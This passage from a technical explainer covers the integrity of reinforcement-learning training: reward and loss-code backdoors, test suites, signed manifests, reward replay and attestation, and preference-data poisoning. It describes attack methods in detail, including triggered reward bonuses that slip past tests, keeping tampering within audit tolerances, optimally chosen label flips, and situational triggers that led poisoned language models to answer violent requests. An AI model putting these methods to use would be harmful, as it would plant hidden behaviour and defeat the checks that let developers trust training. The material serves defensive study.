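| Classifying film reviews | Call any review that contains a chosen name positive | 91.4%, 91.3% | 53%, 98% |

Main-task accuracy never fell by more than 0.4 percentage points, a drop that a reviewer would probably attribute to chance. The face-counting result is the weakest, but it may be the most worrying, because the backdoor made a fairly harmless program covertly identify people. The film-review backdoor needed no action from the attacker after training, since anyone who mentioned the chosen name would activate it.

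Even a crude version of the attack, with equal fixed weights instead of automatic balancing, can work. In another experiment, a model trained to read two-digit numbers also learned hidden tasks, adding or multiplying the digits when a trigger was present. With equal fixed weights, it scored 94.5% on its main task and at least 93% on the hidden ones. With automatic balancing, the figures were 96.0% and 95%. The paper's text puts the main-task advantage of automatic balancing at 3% or more, but its results give about 1.6 points.

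Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also showed that an attacker can write loss code that defeats the main types of backdoor detector available at the time. All their experiments used classifiers trained on labelled examples, and the language model in the film-review test had only 82 million parameters. Loss code in reinforcement learning has similar access to the policy, so the same mechanism should apply, but these experiments don't show how well the attack would work with the noisier updates that rewards produce.

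### Comparing the loss with a trusted copy

The training software calculates gradients using a computational graph, a record of the operations from the model's inputs to the final loss. The attack needs extra calculations, which change this graph. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov propose comparing the graph with a trusted one that an expert has built, checked and signed. At every training step, a separate program confirms that the graph attached to the loss exactly matches the signed version.

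The check has to run at every step because a backdoor can succeed even if the malicious code acts on only some steps. Counting the losses in the graph is not enough because the code can calculate a loss internally without calling the usual loss function.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's prototype lets a user display and compare graphs. The defence assumes that the attacker can change only the loss code and that nobody can tamper with the trusted graph. An insider with wider access might violate either assumption. The defence would also fail if malicious code could update the model without changing the graph, although the researchers knew of no efficient way to do this while preserving accuracy on the main task.

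Comparing computational graphs has a limit in reinforcement learning that it didn't have with their classifiers. The pipeline normally calculates rewards outside the graph and passes them to the loss as plain numbers, so reversing a reward, lowering a safety weight or adding a bonus for recommending a product would leave the graph identical. A comparison that recorded only operations, and not constants, would also miss a change to β. An exact comparison could also raise false alarms, because language-model training may vary its operations from one batch to the next.

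Comparing graphs helps detect hidden additions to the loss, but a team needs other tests to check the loss values. An engineer can calculate the loss by hand for a policy with two actions and compare the result with the code's output on a CPU, where results vary much less than on a GPU.

### Building a test suite

For the reward in the medicines example, a team could write tests that run automatically on every proposed change before a reviewer approves it.

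The simplest tests use fixed examples with known scores. With the safety weight w at 1, answer A must score 1.10 and answer B 1.50. The full set might contain a few hundred answers, including an empty one and any that have crashed the grader before. A refactoring shouldn't change any of these scores, so such a test would very probably have caught the GPT-2 error before training started.

When Ines lowers w to 0.8, the expected scores change to 1.06 and 1.32. She should work them out from the formula and include them in her proposal so that Omar can check them. Many testing tools can instead replace all the expected scores with the new code's output. This is convenient, but the test then records the change instead of checking it. Edits to the tests need as much scrutiny as edits to the reward, because an author who controls both can make them agree.

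Reward models and judging models may give slightly different scores each time, so their tests need a tolerance. Even a tolerance of 0.01 may be too loose, because a style score of that size determined an entire update in the earlier example with four attempts. The suite should therefore check the numbers both before and after normalisation.

An ordering test checks that the better of two answers gets the higher score. It works even when nobody knows the correct score, because the team only has to agree on which answer is better. For example, a working program should score higher than the same program with a bug added. The test should use the final number that reaches the update, because a sign can change at any earlier step.

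The loss needs a similar test of its direction. In the corridor example, the robot starts with a 50% chance of stepping right, and the two actions have weights of +3.05 and −3.05. With a one-parameter policy, one update with a step size of 0.1 should raise that chance to about 54%. If someone has deleted the minus sign from the loss, the chance falls to about 46%. The test takes a fraction of a second and doesn't depend on how the loss code is written.

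The KL penalty needs its own sign test. If two answers have equal rewards, the one whose probability has risen further above the reference should have the lower total after the penalty is applied. In the GPT-2 accident, the penalty seems to have had the correct sign again after the second reversal, so this test would have passed while an ordering test on the reward failed. A team that ran only the KL test could have missed the bug.

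Bounds tests catch cruder faults. Helpfulness and safety both range from 0 to 1, so the total must lie between 0 and 1 + w. A score outside that range, or a missing score, should stop the job. However, a planted bonus can stay inside the range. Adding 0.5 to A's score of 1.10 gives 1.60, which is below the limit of 2.

Other tests change something irrelevant and require the score to stay the same. The suite might replace the user's name or swap one brand of painkiller for an equivalent one. The brand test would reveal a hidden bonus only if the favored brand was among those tried, so it makes sense to draw brands at random from a long list.

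When a grader should score only the answer, the model's private reasoning should not affect the score either. The suite can check this by attaching different reasoning to the same answer and comparing the scores. A grader might receive the reasoning without using it on those examples, so a more direct test for exposure is to put a unique string in the reasoning and search the grader's input for it. If the team also logs which fields each grader receives, it can later work out what share of training episodes an exposure affected.

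The last test is a short trial run. The team trains one policy with the new version and another with the previous version, using the same tasks, and repeats both a few times to see how much the results vary by chance. It should score both policies with both reward functions instead of comparing the average rewards that the runs report, since each run uses a different function. It should also measure the policies on tests that neither function uses and have people read samples of their answers. The GPT-4o update suggests including every change planned for the real run, and the GPT-2 accident suggests doing the trial while someone is awake to stop it.

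The team needs to sample enough answers to detect a changed safety weight. By the earlier calculation, 400 answers from each fully trained policy would include about 7 careless ones with the weight at 1 and 28 with it at 0.8, a difference that chance would rarely produce. With 40 answers from each, the team would expect about one and three, and could conclude very little. A short run only partly trains the policy, so the real difference would be smaller.

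### A sign error and a triggered bonus

Suppose two faulty versions of the medicines reward go through this suite. One reverses the sign of the reward. The other adds 0.5 to answers that omit the warnings, but only when the question contains a certain rare phrase.

| Test | Sign error | Triggered bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed examples: A scores 1.10 and B 1.50 | Fails, with −1.10 and −1.50 | Passes |
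| Ordering: B scores higher than A | Fails, because A leads by 0.40 | Passes, because B leads by 0.40 |
| Bounds: every score is from 0 to 2 | Fails | Passes |
| Irrelevant changes leave the score alone | Passes | Passes |
| Short trial run | Fails if the policy has had time to change | Passes |

The ordering test is enough on its own to catch the sign error, and it is the hardest of these tests to defeat by accident. If an engineer regenerates the fixed scores using the faulty code, the fixed-score test passes. If the code also adds 2 to every score, A gets 0.90 and B gets 0.50, so the bounds test passes too. The ordering test still fails because a careless answer has scored higher than a careful one.

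The triggered bonus passes every test because none of the test examples contains the phrase. Suppose the phrase appears in 20 of the 100,000 training tasks. A trial run on 5,000 tasks drawn at random has a 37% chance of including none of them, and including one or two would hardly affect the averages. In the full run, the bonus raises A's score to 1.60 on those questions, against 1.50 for B. If both answers start out equally likely and β is 0.1, the best policy would give the careful answer 27% of the time when the phrase is present and 98% of the time otherwise. Real training might not shift the policy that far on 20 tasks, but anyone who relied on the test suite would still have been wrong to trust this code.

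A reward trigger has to appear in training to teach the policy anything, so the team can look for it before the run. It can take several recorded or newly sampled attempts at every task in the final set, score them with both the old and new versions of the code, and list each difference that the proposal doesn't explain. If the proposal lowers w by 0.2, each attempt's reward should fall by exactly 0.2 times its safety score. An attempt whose reward rises by nearly half a point would stand out in that list, though not in an average. The team has to sample enough attempts to include the kind of answer the trigger rewards, and has to repeat the comparison if anyone adds tasks afterwards.

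This comparison doesn't help with loss code, which can create its own triggered inputs, as it did in Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's attack. For both reward and loss code, a coverage tool can list the lines that no test has run. A condition triggered by a rare phrase will often be on that list, and the reviewer can withhold approval until the code's author explains it and adds a test that activates it. This method doesn't work for a judge prompt or a reward model, because neither has such lines to list.

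## Checking that the approved version is the one that ran

Omar's review and the team's tests apply to one version of the reward, but a training job can run a different one. Someone might swap a file after the approval or start the job with different settings. To guard against this, the team can fingerprint the approved version and compare it with the fingerprint of the version the job loads. Later, the team can recompute some of the logged rewards with the approved version and check that they match.

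### From approval to training run

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a number of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits, which people usually write as 64 characters. Changing the safety weight in a settings file from 0.8 to 0.4 gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash as a given file.

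A hash is little use if an attacker can replace both the file and the stored hash, so the team's approval service digitally signs each hash with a private key and publishes the matching public key. Anyone can check a signature with the public key, but only someone with the private key can make a valid one.

For the medicines reward, the procedure has four steps:

1. When Omar approves a version, the approval service hashes every file in it, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest.
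2. At launch, a loader checks the signature, hashes the files it is about to load and stops the job if any hash differs from the manifest.
3. When the run ends, the training platform writes a provenance record that contains the manifest's hash, the settings the job used and the hash of the finished weights. The platform signs this record with its own key.
4. Before release, a reviewer hashes the weights, finds the provenance record with that hash and traces it back to the manifest and Omar's approval.

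The loader should accept only the approval service's signature. If it accepted any employee's, Ines could sign her own edit. The loader also needs a list of current versions, because a version that the team withdrew over a flaw still has a valid signature.

Banerjee and Aarne point out that verifying a model's weights during training is hard because every update changes them, so there is no stable hash to compare against. A reward function is easier to verify because it normally stays the same throughout a run. The team can check it at launch and at every restart. If the team retrains the reward model partway through, each new version needs its own approval and hash.

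### What a hash can miss

A reward consists of several kinds of file, and a change can get past the check in a different way for each:

| Part | What to hash | What could still escape the check |
|---|---|---|
| Reward and loss code | Every source file in the approved version | A library that replaces functions in memory |
| Container image (the packaged software in which a job runs) | The image itself, since its name may point to another image tomorrow | Packages that the job downloads when it starts |
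| Configuration | The final settings, after the launcher has combined every source of them | A setting that the code changes later in the run |
| Reward-model weights | Every weights file, with the model's settings and tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens) | A remote scoring service that loads other weights |
| Grader data | Hidden tests, reference answers and judge prompts | Tests that the grader downloads or generates during the run |

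Suppose the launch command still accepts a safety weight, and Ines enters 0.4. The settings file contains the approved 0.8, so its hash matches the manifest and the loader lets the job start. The command-line value then replaces the file's value in memory. To catch this, the launcher has to combine the settings file, the environment variables and the command line, and then compare the result with the approved settings.

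A remote grader is harder to check, because someone can change the service without changing its address. The service could sign each batch of scores together with the hash of the model it loaded. This works only if the people who can change the model can't use the signing key.

Where the check runs also matters. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) argues that anyone able to run arbitrary code on the training machines could bypass the checks and falsify the record. Its prototype platform therefore lets users supply only data, a base model and parameters, and trains the model with a fixed program. The platform hashes the inputs and outputs, records the configuration and container image, and signs the result. In the paper's evaluation, it reliably detected unauthorised changes to the artefacts and had a negligible effect on performance.

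However, the prototype supports only pre-approved classification and regression tasks in TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, so a researcher who writes a new grader every week could not use it. A reinforcement learning team could instead let the job's code vary and have a separate part of the platform hash everything the job receives and hold the signing key. This would reliably record what went into the job, though not everything the code then did.

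Verification tools need protection too. The AIBoMGen prototype scans its container images with Trivy, a scanner that attackers later compromised to reach LiteLLM.

### Guidance and available tools

Booth and colleagues list cryptographic hashes, digital signatures and multi-party authorisation as protections for model weights (PS.1.3.R4). They also recommend continuously monitoring the integrity of weights and configuration parameters (PS.1.3.R2), providing hashes or signatures for a model and its components (PS.2.1.R1), and signing changes to the model (PS.2.1.R2). The last two mainly help customers check what they receive, but a training team can use the same signatures.

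Booth and colleagues recommend tracking the libraries, frameworks and pipelines used to build a model (PS.3.2.R1), and suggest recording the versions of compilers, interpreters and build tools (PW.6.2.C1). They also recommend verifying acquired components, including reward models and configuration parameters, before use (PW.4.4.R1). None of these items covers how to handle a launch-time override, so a team could hash its settings file and still miss Ines's 0.4. However, they also ask organisations to document which parts their secure practices don't cover, and the last column of the table above would be a reasonable start.

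SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an industry specification for protecting software as it passes from source code to finished product. Its *Build* levels differ mainly in how hard it is to forge a provenance record. At level 1 a record exists, but forging it is trivial. At level 2 a hosted platform generates and signs the record, which prevents tampering after the build and deters employees who fear dismissal. At level 3 the platform must also stop runs from influencing one another and keep the signing keys away from user-defined steps. Only level 3 aims to prevent insiders from tampering during the build. A training job runs code that researchers write, so a team worried about insiders needs something equivalent to level 3.

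In November 2025, SLSA version 1.2 added a Source Track that covers threats in writing, reviewing and managing code (SLSA, 2025). The track's third level focuses on continuously enforcing technical controls, which is relevant to Dana's attack through the review rule. SLSA's *Current activities* lists two more tracks, for build machines and third-party dependencies, that are still drafts. SLSA is about building software, so a team that adopts it has to treat a training run as a build and the reward as one of its inputs.

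The in-toto framework provides a format for the records. Each statement identifies files by their hashes and attaches a claim about them, called a predicate. Because in-toto accepts proposals for new predicate types, a team could define one that lists the reward weights, β, γ and clipping limits that a job used. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which hosts open-source infrastructure projects, announced in-toto's graduation in April 2025 and described it as able to verify every step in the software lifecycle (CNCF, 2025).

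*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format for signing model files from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), which puts one signature over a manifest of hashes. The manifest can cover weights, configuration files, tokenizers and datasets, so they pass or fail the check together. This suits a reward model because someone can change its scores by altering its settings without changing its weights.

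In OpenSSF's July 2026 podcast *Signing the Future*, Maruseac explains that the signing library treats a model as a collection of files, so it needs almost no changes to sign datasets or instructions for AI agents. A team could also use it to sign one folder containing its grader code, judge prompts, settings and reward model.

The tools are usable but still changing. NVIDIA's *Trustworthy AI / Cybersecurity* describes signing each model version in this format, but Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the package page for the October release, still classified the software as alpha. In July 2026, Maruseac expected version 1.2 soon. The existing format holds only one predicate per file, and version 2 should combine many, such as evaluation results and a model's ancestry. An initial proposal gave each signature its own line in a shared file, but Maruseac noted that somebody could delete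 a line. An insider could do this to remove the record of a failed test.

OpenSSF recommends signing through Sigstore, a service that doesn't require signers to manage a long-lived key that could leak, as LiteLLM's did. Sigstore also records each signing in a log that accepts additions but not edits. A company can monitor this log for unexpected signatures under its name, and it can run a private instance to keep its signing activity confidential.

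### Recomputing a sample of rewards

Hashes cover the files that a job loaded. The team can use replay to check the rewards that the job then computed. The job logs each task, each answer and the reward used in the update. An auditor draws a random sample from the log, scores those answers again with the approved version on a separate machine, and compares the new rewards with the logged ones.

Replay would expose Ines's override immediately. Under the approved safety weight of 0.8, answer A should earn 1.06 and answer B 1.32, but the log would contain 0.98 and 0.96. The override affects nearly every answer, so almost any sample would include an affected answer.

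Detecting a rare change takes more samples. If someone altered a fraction p of the rewards, one random draw misses the altered rewards with probability 1 − p, and n independent draws all miss them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a 95% chance, n must be at least log 0.05 / log(1 − p), which is close to 3/p when p is small.

| Share of rewards altered | Samples for a 95% chance | Samples for a 99% chance |
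|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 300 | about 460 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 4,600 |
| 0.025% (250 of 1,000,000 episodes) | about 12,000 | about 18,400 |

The figure of 250 comes from the experiment in which that many malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor during pre-training. It gives a demanding case to plan for, not an estimate of how many altered rewards an attacker would need. Even in that case, the 12,000 samples are only 1.2% of the episodes, so replaying them would add roughly 1.2% to the grading work. If the grader is a short program, the team may be able to replay every reward. It also makes sense to replay rewards during the run, before the team has spent weeks training on bad ones.

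If the pipeline normalises rewards across attempts at the same task, the auditor should draw whole tasks, including every attempt, and recompute the normalised values too. Then p is the share of tasks affected and n is the number of tasks drawn. Replaying rewards doesn't check the loss, because someone could delete the minus sign in the loss and every logged reward would still be correct.

Replay depends on a trustworthy log. If malicious code changes a reward after the job logs it, the auditor's recomputed reward will match the log even though the policy learned from a different value. The job should therefore log the reward at the last point before the update and send it to storage that neither the job nor the researchers can edit. Code that controls the whole job could still log one value and use another, so replay is convincing only when combined with controls on what code the job can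 run.

The sample must also be random and unpredictable to the attacker. If Ines knows that the auditor checks every hundredth episode, she can tamper only with the others. The auditor should draw the sample only after the logging service has signed a hash of that day's log, and should use random numbers from outside the research team.

Finally, the calculation assumes that recomputing an untampered reward gives the same value. This is realistic for a grader that compares a final answer with a known one, but often not for a judging model.

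### When scores vary between runs

A judging model may sample its wording at random. Even a reward model without random sampling can give the same input slightly different scores in different batches, because the GPU may add numbers in a different order and rounding makes the order matter. The same code can also pass a test suite with time limits on an idle machine and fail it on a busy one.

An auditor therefore needs a tolerance, and an attacker can avoid detection by keeping changes to the scores within it. Suppose a judge's scores for the same answer are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05. The difference between the logged score and the replayed one then has a standard deviation of about 0.07. With a tolerance of 0.2, an audit of 12,000 honest scores would produce about 56 false alarms. A tolerance of 0.3 would reduce the expected number to below one, so an overworked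 auditor would probably prefer it.

An attacker could then add 0.1 to the reward for every answer that recommends a certain product, and this would rarely trigger an alarm. Under the KL formula with β = 0.1, that bonus multiplies the odds of such an answer by about 2.7.

Averages reveal more than individual comparisons. Suppose 1% of the sampled answers, or 120, recommend the product, and their logged scores exceed the replayed ones by 0.1 on average. Chance would typically move that average by only about 0.006, so the bonus is easy to detect. But the auditor has to know which answers to group. Across all 12,000 answers, the average difference is 0.001, about one and a half times what chance typically produces, and an attacker could cancel it by slightly lowering other scores. The auditor should therefore compare averages by topic, product and any other feature that someone might want to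 favour.

Random variation on replay can also hide tampering with pass-or-fail graders. If 1% of untampered results change on replay, a sample of 3,000 contains about 30 mismatches, give or take five or six. An attack on 0.1% of episodes would add about three more, too few to stand out from that variation.

Reducing the variation is usually better than widening the tolerance. The team can fix random seeds, replay the same batches on the same type of hardware, and log the judge's full response. The auditor can then exactly recompute every step after that response, including extracting the score and combining it with others, and use a statistical comparison only for the response itself.

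### Hardware attestation

All these checks rely on the machine that performs them, and Dana, who administers the machines, could alter the loader. Hardware attestation moves some of that trust to a security chip. As the computer starts, the chip records hashes of the software being loaded. It then signs the hashes so that a remote verifier can compare them with expected values. A trusted execution environment isolates a program so that even the machine's administrator should not be able to read or change its memory.

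Vandendriessche and colleagues review three research systems that use such hardware. AICert ties the training configuration, hashes of the data and the resulting weights to measurements made as the machine boots. Atlas runs on Intel's TDX, a trusted execution environment, and logs training steps in a ledger that nobody can edit. Laminator produces verifiable statements about a model's training and behaviour.

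Vandendriessche and colleagues object that trusted hardware adds cost, ties users to particular suppliers and has a history of side-channel vulnerabilities, which let attackers infer protected data from effects such as timing. They also note that AICert gives only a coarse view of what happens while a program runs. They have an interest in the comparison because their own platform avoids this hardware. However, they expect later versions could add it to support a wider range of code.

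Attestation would make Dana's attack considerably harder. It would help much less against Ines if the attested program still accepted a safety weight at launch, because the chip would correctly confirm that the approved program was running. The hardware also has to measure the final settings.

### Proving that a whole run happened as claimed

An auditor could check the loss as well as the rewards by repeating the training updates. Banerjee and Aarne see promise in replicable runs that outsiders can audit. They list what a full record of each update might include: the weights before and after, gradients, optimiser states (the training algorithm's running averages), settings, random seeds and the batch of data.

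Saving the training state after every update would probably create major storage bottlenecks. With a common optimiser and 32-bit numbers, the weights and optimiser states take 12 bytes per parameter. For a model with 8 billion parameters, that is roughly 96 gigabytes per update, or 96 terabytes over 1,000 updates. Saving the state only once every 100 updates cuts the total to about one terabyte, but the auditor must then repeat 100 updates to check the interval between two saves.

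Sampling saves less computation here than it does with rewards. If an attacker tampered with one interval out of ten, replaying one at random has only a 10% chance of finding it, and replaying nine has a 90% chance. An audit that is nearly certain to find the tampering therefore takes almost as much computation as the original updates. The auditor can reuse the logged answers instead of generating them again, but then has to trust that the policy produced them.

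Each update starts from the result of the previous one, so rounding differences can make two untampered runs diverge, and the auditor again needs a tolerance. A cryptographic proof of training would let a verifier check the run without repeating it, but producing the proof takes far more computation than the training itself.

Researchers have so far demonstrated verifiable training only on workloads much simpler than a frontier reinforcement learning run. AIBoMGen, published in January 2026, handles classification and regression on tables and images, and AICert supports fine-tuning inside one predefined container. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) conclude that verifying integrity during training needs further research. For now, a team will probably get more from checking the final settings and replaying rewards than from trying to verify the entire run.

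### Approved faults

The triggered bonus that passed the test suite would also pass these checks. Its code is part of the approved version, so the hash matches the manifest and the signature is valid. When a question contains the rare phrase, answer A earns 1.60 in the log and 1.60 again on replay. A trusted chip would confirm that the approved code ran, and a perfect proof of training would confirm that the policy learned from exactly those rewards. Each method compares the run with the approved version, and none checks whether the approved reward was correct. Only review and testing can do that, so a team shouldn't treat a valid signature as a replacement for either.

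When somebody finds such a fault, the team needs the records again to identify which models learned from it. Maruseac describes how GUAC, an OpenSSF tool that links provenance records, could find every model trained on an outdated dataset. The same kind of search could find every model trained with a faulty grader if the team recorded the grader's hash for each run, including experiments that nobody expected to release.

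## Protecting preference labels, user ratings and reward models

A signature on a preference dataset shows that nobody has edited the file since it was approved, but not that the people who wrote the records were honest. The judgements come from annotators, outside suppliers and sometimes users, and a false judgement can look exactly like a difference of opinion. The harm that a few false judgements can do depends on how training turns choices into scores.

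### From choices to scores

Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives the probability that a judge prefers one answer to another:

P(judge prefers y₁ to y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

The reward model's loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, so training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. Adding 5 to every score doesn't change the loss, because the formula uses only the difference between two answers' scores.

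Suppose 100 annotators compare the two answers about medicines, and 90 of them choose B, the careful one. The best-fitting gap satisfies σ(gap) = 0.9, so B leads by log(90/10), or 2.20. If someone flips votes for B, the lead shrinks and then reverses:

| Labels flipped | Votes for B | B's lead over A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 2.20 |
| 10 | 80 | 1.39 |
| 40 | 50 | 0 |
| 80 | 10 | −2.20 |

Scattered label flips do little damage. If someone flips a random 10% of the labels in a large dataset, a 90% majority becomes an 82% majority, and its lead in log-odds falls from 2.20 to 1.52. Majorities reverse only when more than half the labels are flipped.

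Concentrated flips are much more dangerous. If only these 100 of the dataset's 100,000 records concern combining medicines, 80 flips affect just 0.08% of the dataset, but they could reverse the preference on this subject while hardly changing the reward model's average accuracy. A real reward model also generalises from similar records, so honest judgements about other health questions would pull it back somewhat towards B, and the flips could affect its scores on those questions.

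### Training without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on preference records without fitting a reward model first. Under the KL penalty, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀ exp(r/β). Solving for r gives β log(π/π₀), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one score is subtracted from another, so the Bradley–Terry loss becomes

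−log σ( β log( π(y₁ | x) / π₀(y₁ | x) ) − β log( π(y₂ | x) / π₀(y₂ | x) ) )

DPO trains the policy directly on preference labels, without a separate reward model. This removes a large file that someone could swap, but it also removes a chance to catch false labels before they affect the policy. A team with a reward model can check how it orders a few thousand pairs of answers before using it to train a policy. A team using DPO can still calculate the implicit reward, β log(π/π₀), for any answer, but by then the policy has already learned from the labels.

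### Choosing which labels to flip

An insider who can read and edit the whole dataset can choose which labels to flip instead of flipping them at random. For a record whose preferred answer leads by d, the slope of the loss with respect to d is σ(d) − 1. Flipping the label changes the slope to σ(d), a difference of exactly 1 for any d.

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, build an attack on this property. They study DPO with log-linear policies, in which the logarithm of an answer's probability is a weighted sum of fixed features, up to a constant for each prompt. Each flip then shifts the gradient by

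o β Δψ

where o is +1 or −1 depending on the original label, and Δψ is the difference between the two answers' features. The shift stays the same throughout training. The attacker therefore needs a set of flips whose shifts cancel the gradient of the honest loss at the target policy, so that training settles there.

Finding the smallest such set is computationally hard in general, but approximate methods can work well. In one test on 50 comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, both of Yang and colleagues' methods found exactly the seven labels to flip, and the faster one took about a ten-thousandth of a second. On the paper's measure, the policy retrained on the altered labels was 0.224 from the clean policy and within about 0.012 of the target.

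The test favoured the attacker in two ways. Seven labels out of 50 is 14% of the data. The researchers also derived the target from seven flips they had already chosen, so a solution had to exist. A real attacker starts with a target behaviour and may find that no set of flips produces it.

Yang and colleagues also give conditions under which K flips must fail. One is

(‖g‖ − ε)² > B²( K + μK(K − 1) )

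Here g is the honest gradient at the target policy, ε is the attacker's tolerance, B is the length of the largest single shift, and μ, between 0 and 1, is the greatest similarity in direction between any two shifts. With B at 0.2, the condition rules out success with ten flips if ‖g‖ − ε is above 0.63 for μ = 0, or above 2.0 for μ = 1. Ten flips can therefore move the gradient about three times as far when the records resemble one another, because their shifts point in similar directions and add up.

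This condition helps explain why a cluster of similar records about one subject is an attractive target for tampering, but a team can't use it to certify that a language model is safe. It concerns one target policy at a time, and in neural networks the effect of flipping a label generally changes as the parameters change.

### Poisoned preferences in language models

Researchers showed in 2023 and 2024 that attackers could poison language models through preference data. Rando and Tramèr tampered with human feedback so that the model obeyed harmful requests whenever the prompt contained one secret word. RankPoison made answers much longer when a trigger was present. Best-of-Venom injected false preference pairs and used natural phrases as triggers. PoisonBench offered a standard way to compare models' vulnerability.

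*GREAT* (Dutta, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes the early attacks, including the first three of these, as needing 1 to 5% of the data. *SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) cites lower figures from other work of the period: 0.5% for a backdoor planted through DPO, and 0.3% for an attack that selected which labels to flip.

A single secret trigger word is fairly easy to search for. GREAT instead uses a type of situation as the trigger, aiming to make the poisoned model help with a violent request when the user sounds angry. The attacker, like an annotator, can alter a small share of the preference records but knows nothing about the training settings. With 1% of the records poisoned, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave harmful answers to 72% of violent requests accompanied by angry phrases it had not seen in training, rising to 86% with 10% poisoned. A model poisoned with one fixed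 word reached only 48% and 51% on the same angry phrases.

*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) considers a supplier whose poisoned dataset plants a backdoor in a model and also raises its score on a public benchmark, which gives the developer a reason to use the dataset. Most of the experiments used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers. In all 30 configurations, the benchmark score rose and the backdoor worked on 82% to 100% of new inputs containing the trigger.

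The same approach was much less effective with DPO. Wu and colleagues poisoned 10% of the preference pairs so that the model would volunteer a negative opinion of AI whenever the subject came up. The behaviour rose from 1% to 30% of new prompts in Pythia-2.8B, but only from 1% to 7% in Qwen2.5-7B.

In Guo and colleagues' attack on training tasks, an automatic checker supplied the rewards. Each poisoned task combined an ordinary checkable problem with a harmful request so that a refusal earned no reward. The checker scored every final answer correctly, so recomputing the rewards would reveal no discrepancy. The trigger produced harmful answers 9 to 25% of the time before training, depending on the model, and 61 to 76% of the time afterwards. Performance on normal tasks and safety without the trigger stayed close to those of a model trained on clean tasks.

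| Attack | Training method | Data poisoned | Target behaviour when triggered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutta and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | Supervised fine-tuning, then DPO | 1% | 72% |
| The same | The same | 10% | 86% |
| Wu and colleagues, Pythia-2.8B | DPO | 10% | 30% |
| Wu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | DPO | 10% | 7% |
| Wu and colleagues, two models of 3 to 4 billion parameters | Supervised fine-tuning | 2–10% | 82–100% |
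| Guo and colleagues, five models | Reinforcement learning with an automatic checker | 200 tasks, about 2% | 61–76% |

### Why the effects differ so much

Supervised fine-tuning directly raises the probability of the poisoned answer, while DPO only has to raise it relative to the rejected answer. Suppose a model gives the poisoned answer a probability of 0.01% and the harmless, rejected answer 0.1%. Training could lower the rejected answer to 0.001% without changing the poisoned answer's probability. The poisoned answer would then be ten times as likely as the rejected one, but the model would still write something else more than 99.9% of the time.

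Wu and colleagues suggest this explanation and have some evidence for it. After training, Pythia gave the poisoned answer the higher probability in 98.7% of the poisoned pairs, up from 6.5%, and Qwen did so in 99.6%, up from 1.3%. Both models had learned the poisoned labels almost perfectly, but their responses to new prompts usually did not reflect them. The researchers ran each configuration once, so some of the difference between 30% and 7% may be due to chance.

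The objective alone can't explain the results in the table, because Dutta and colleagues also used DPO and reached 86% with the same share of poisoned data. They poisoned the supervised stage as well, whereas Wu and colleagues started from public models whose supervised training didn't include the poison. The behaviours also had different starting points, which matters because training strengthens an existing behaviour more easily than it creates a new one. The poisoned Llama model responded harmfully to 28% of normal inputs, so its safety training was probably weak, while volunteering a negative opinion of AI was rare in the other two models.

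Training a separate reward model seems to offer slight protection against poisoned data. When Dutta and colleagues poisoned 10% of the data for Gemma-2B, the attack succeeded on 76% of unseen triggers with DPO and on 69% with a pipeline that trained a reward model first. Guo and colleagues also found attacks through a reward model the hardest to carry out, but they used at most 200 poisoned examples.

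Whether a larger dataset dilutes the poison seems to depend on the attacker's goal. Guo and colleagues planted a backdoor, a response to a rare trigger, and found that 200 tasks worked about equally well with different amounts of clean data. Few honest records contain the trigger, so the attacker doesn't have to outweigh the whole dataset. Yang and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Nika and others about forcing a whole policy. That does require outweighing the honest records, so the number of added preference pairs must grow in proportion to the dataset. Collecting more data is therefore a poor defence against backdoors.

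### Ratings from ordinary users

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hilel, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) describes how attackers can exploit user feedback to inject unauthorised knowledge into a model, and how that knowledge then reaches all the model's users. The GPT-4o update showed that thumbs-up ratings can noticeably change a released model even without an attack.

Users write the prompts for the answers they rate, so they can request a falsehood and then rate it highly, which an annotator who only judges answers the developer supplies cannot do. A developer can make this harder by discarding ratings of answers whose main claim came from the user's prompt.

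Limiting each account's influence also helps, if the limit applies to each subject separately. Suppose users have submitted 300 honest ratings on a narrow subject, and 270 favour the accurate answer. An attacker needs 240 opposing ratings to produce a tie. A single account could supply them all, even under an overall limit of 1,000 ratings a month. If the system counts at most three ratings per account on each subject, the attacker needs 80 accounts. On a popular subject with 30,000 honest ratings split the same way, the attacker would need 8,000.

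A determined attacker can buy or create 80 accounts. The developer can give little weight to new accounts and look for groups that rate the same unusual subjects at the same time. A safer option is to use ratings only to select answers for paid annotators to judge, though this loses some of the speed and scale that make user feedback attractive.

### Checks on annotators

When several annotators judge each pair, one dishonest person has much less power. Suppose honest annotators choose the better answer 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. A majority of three is then right 89.6% of the time. If one of the three always votes for the worse answer, the majority is right only when both of the others are, which happens 64% of the time. The better answer's lead in Bradley–Terry score falls from 2.15 to 0.58 but doesn't reverse. If the dishonest annotator supplied the only label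 for each pair, the worse answer would win every time.

Taking the majority label from three annotators triples the cost of labelling and fails if two of the three collude. The team should assign annotators to comparisons at random and verify their identities, so that one person can't form a majority using several accounts.

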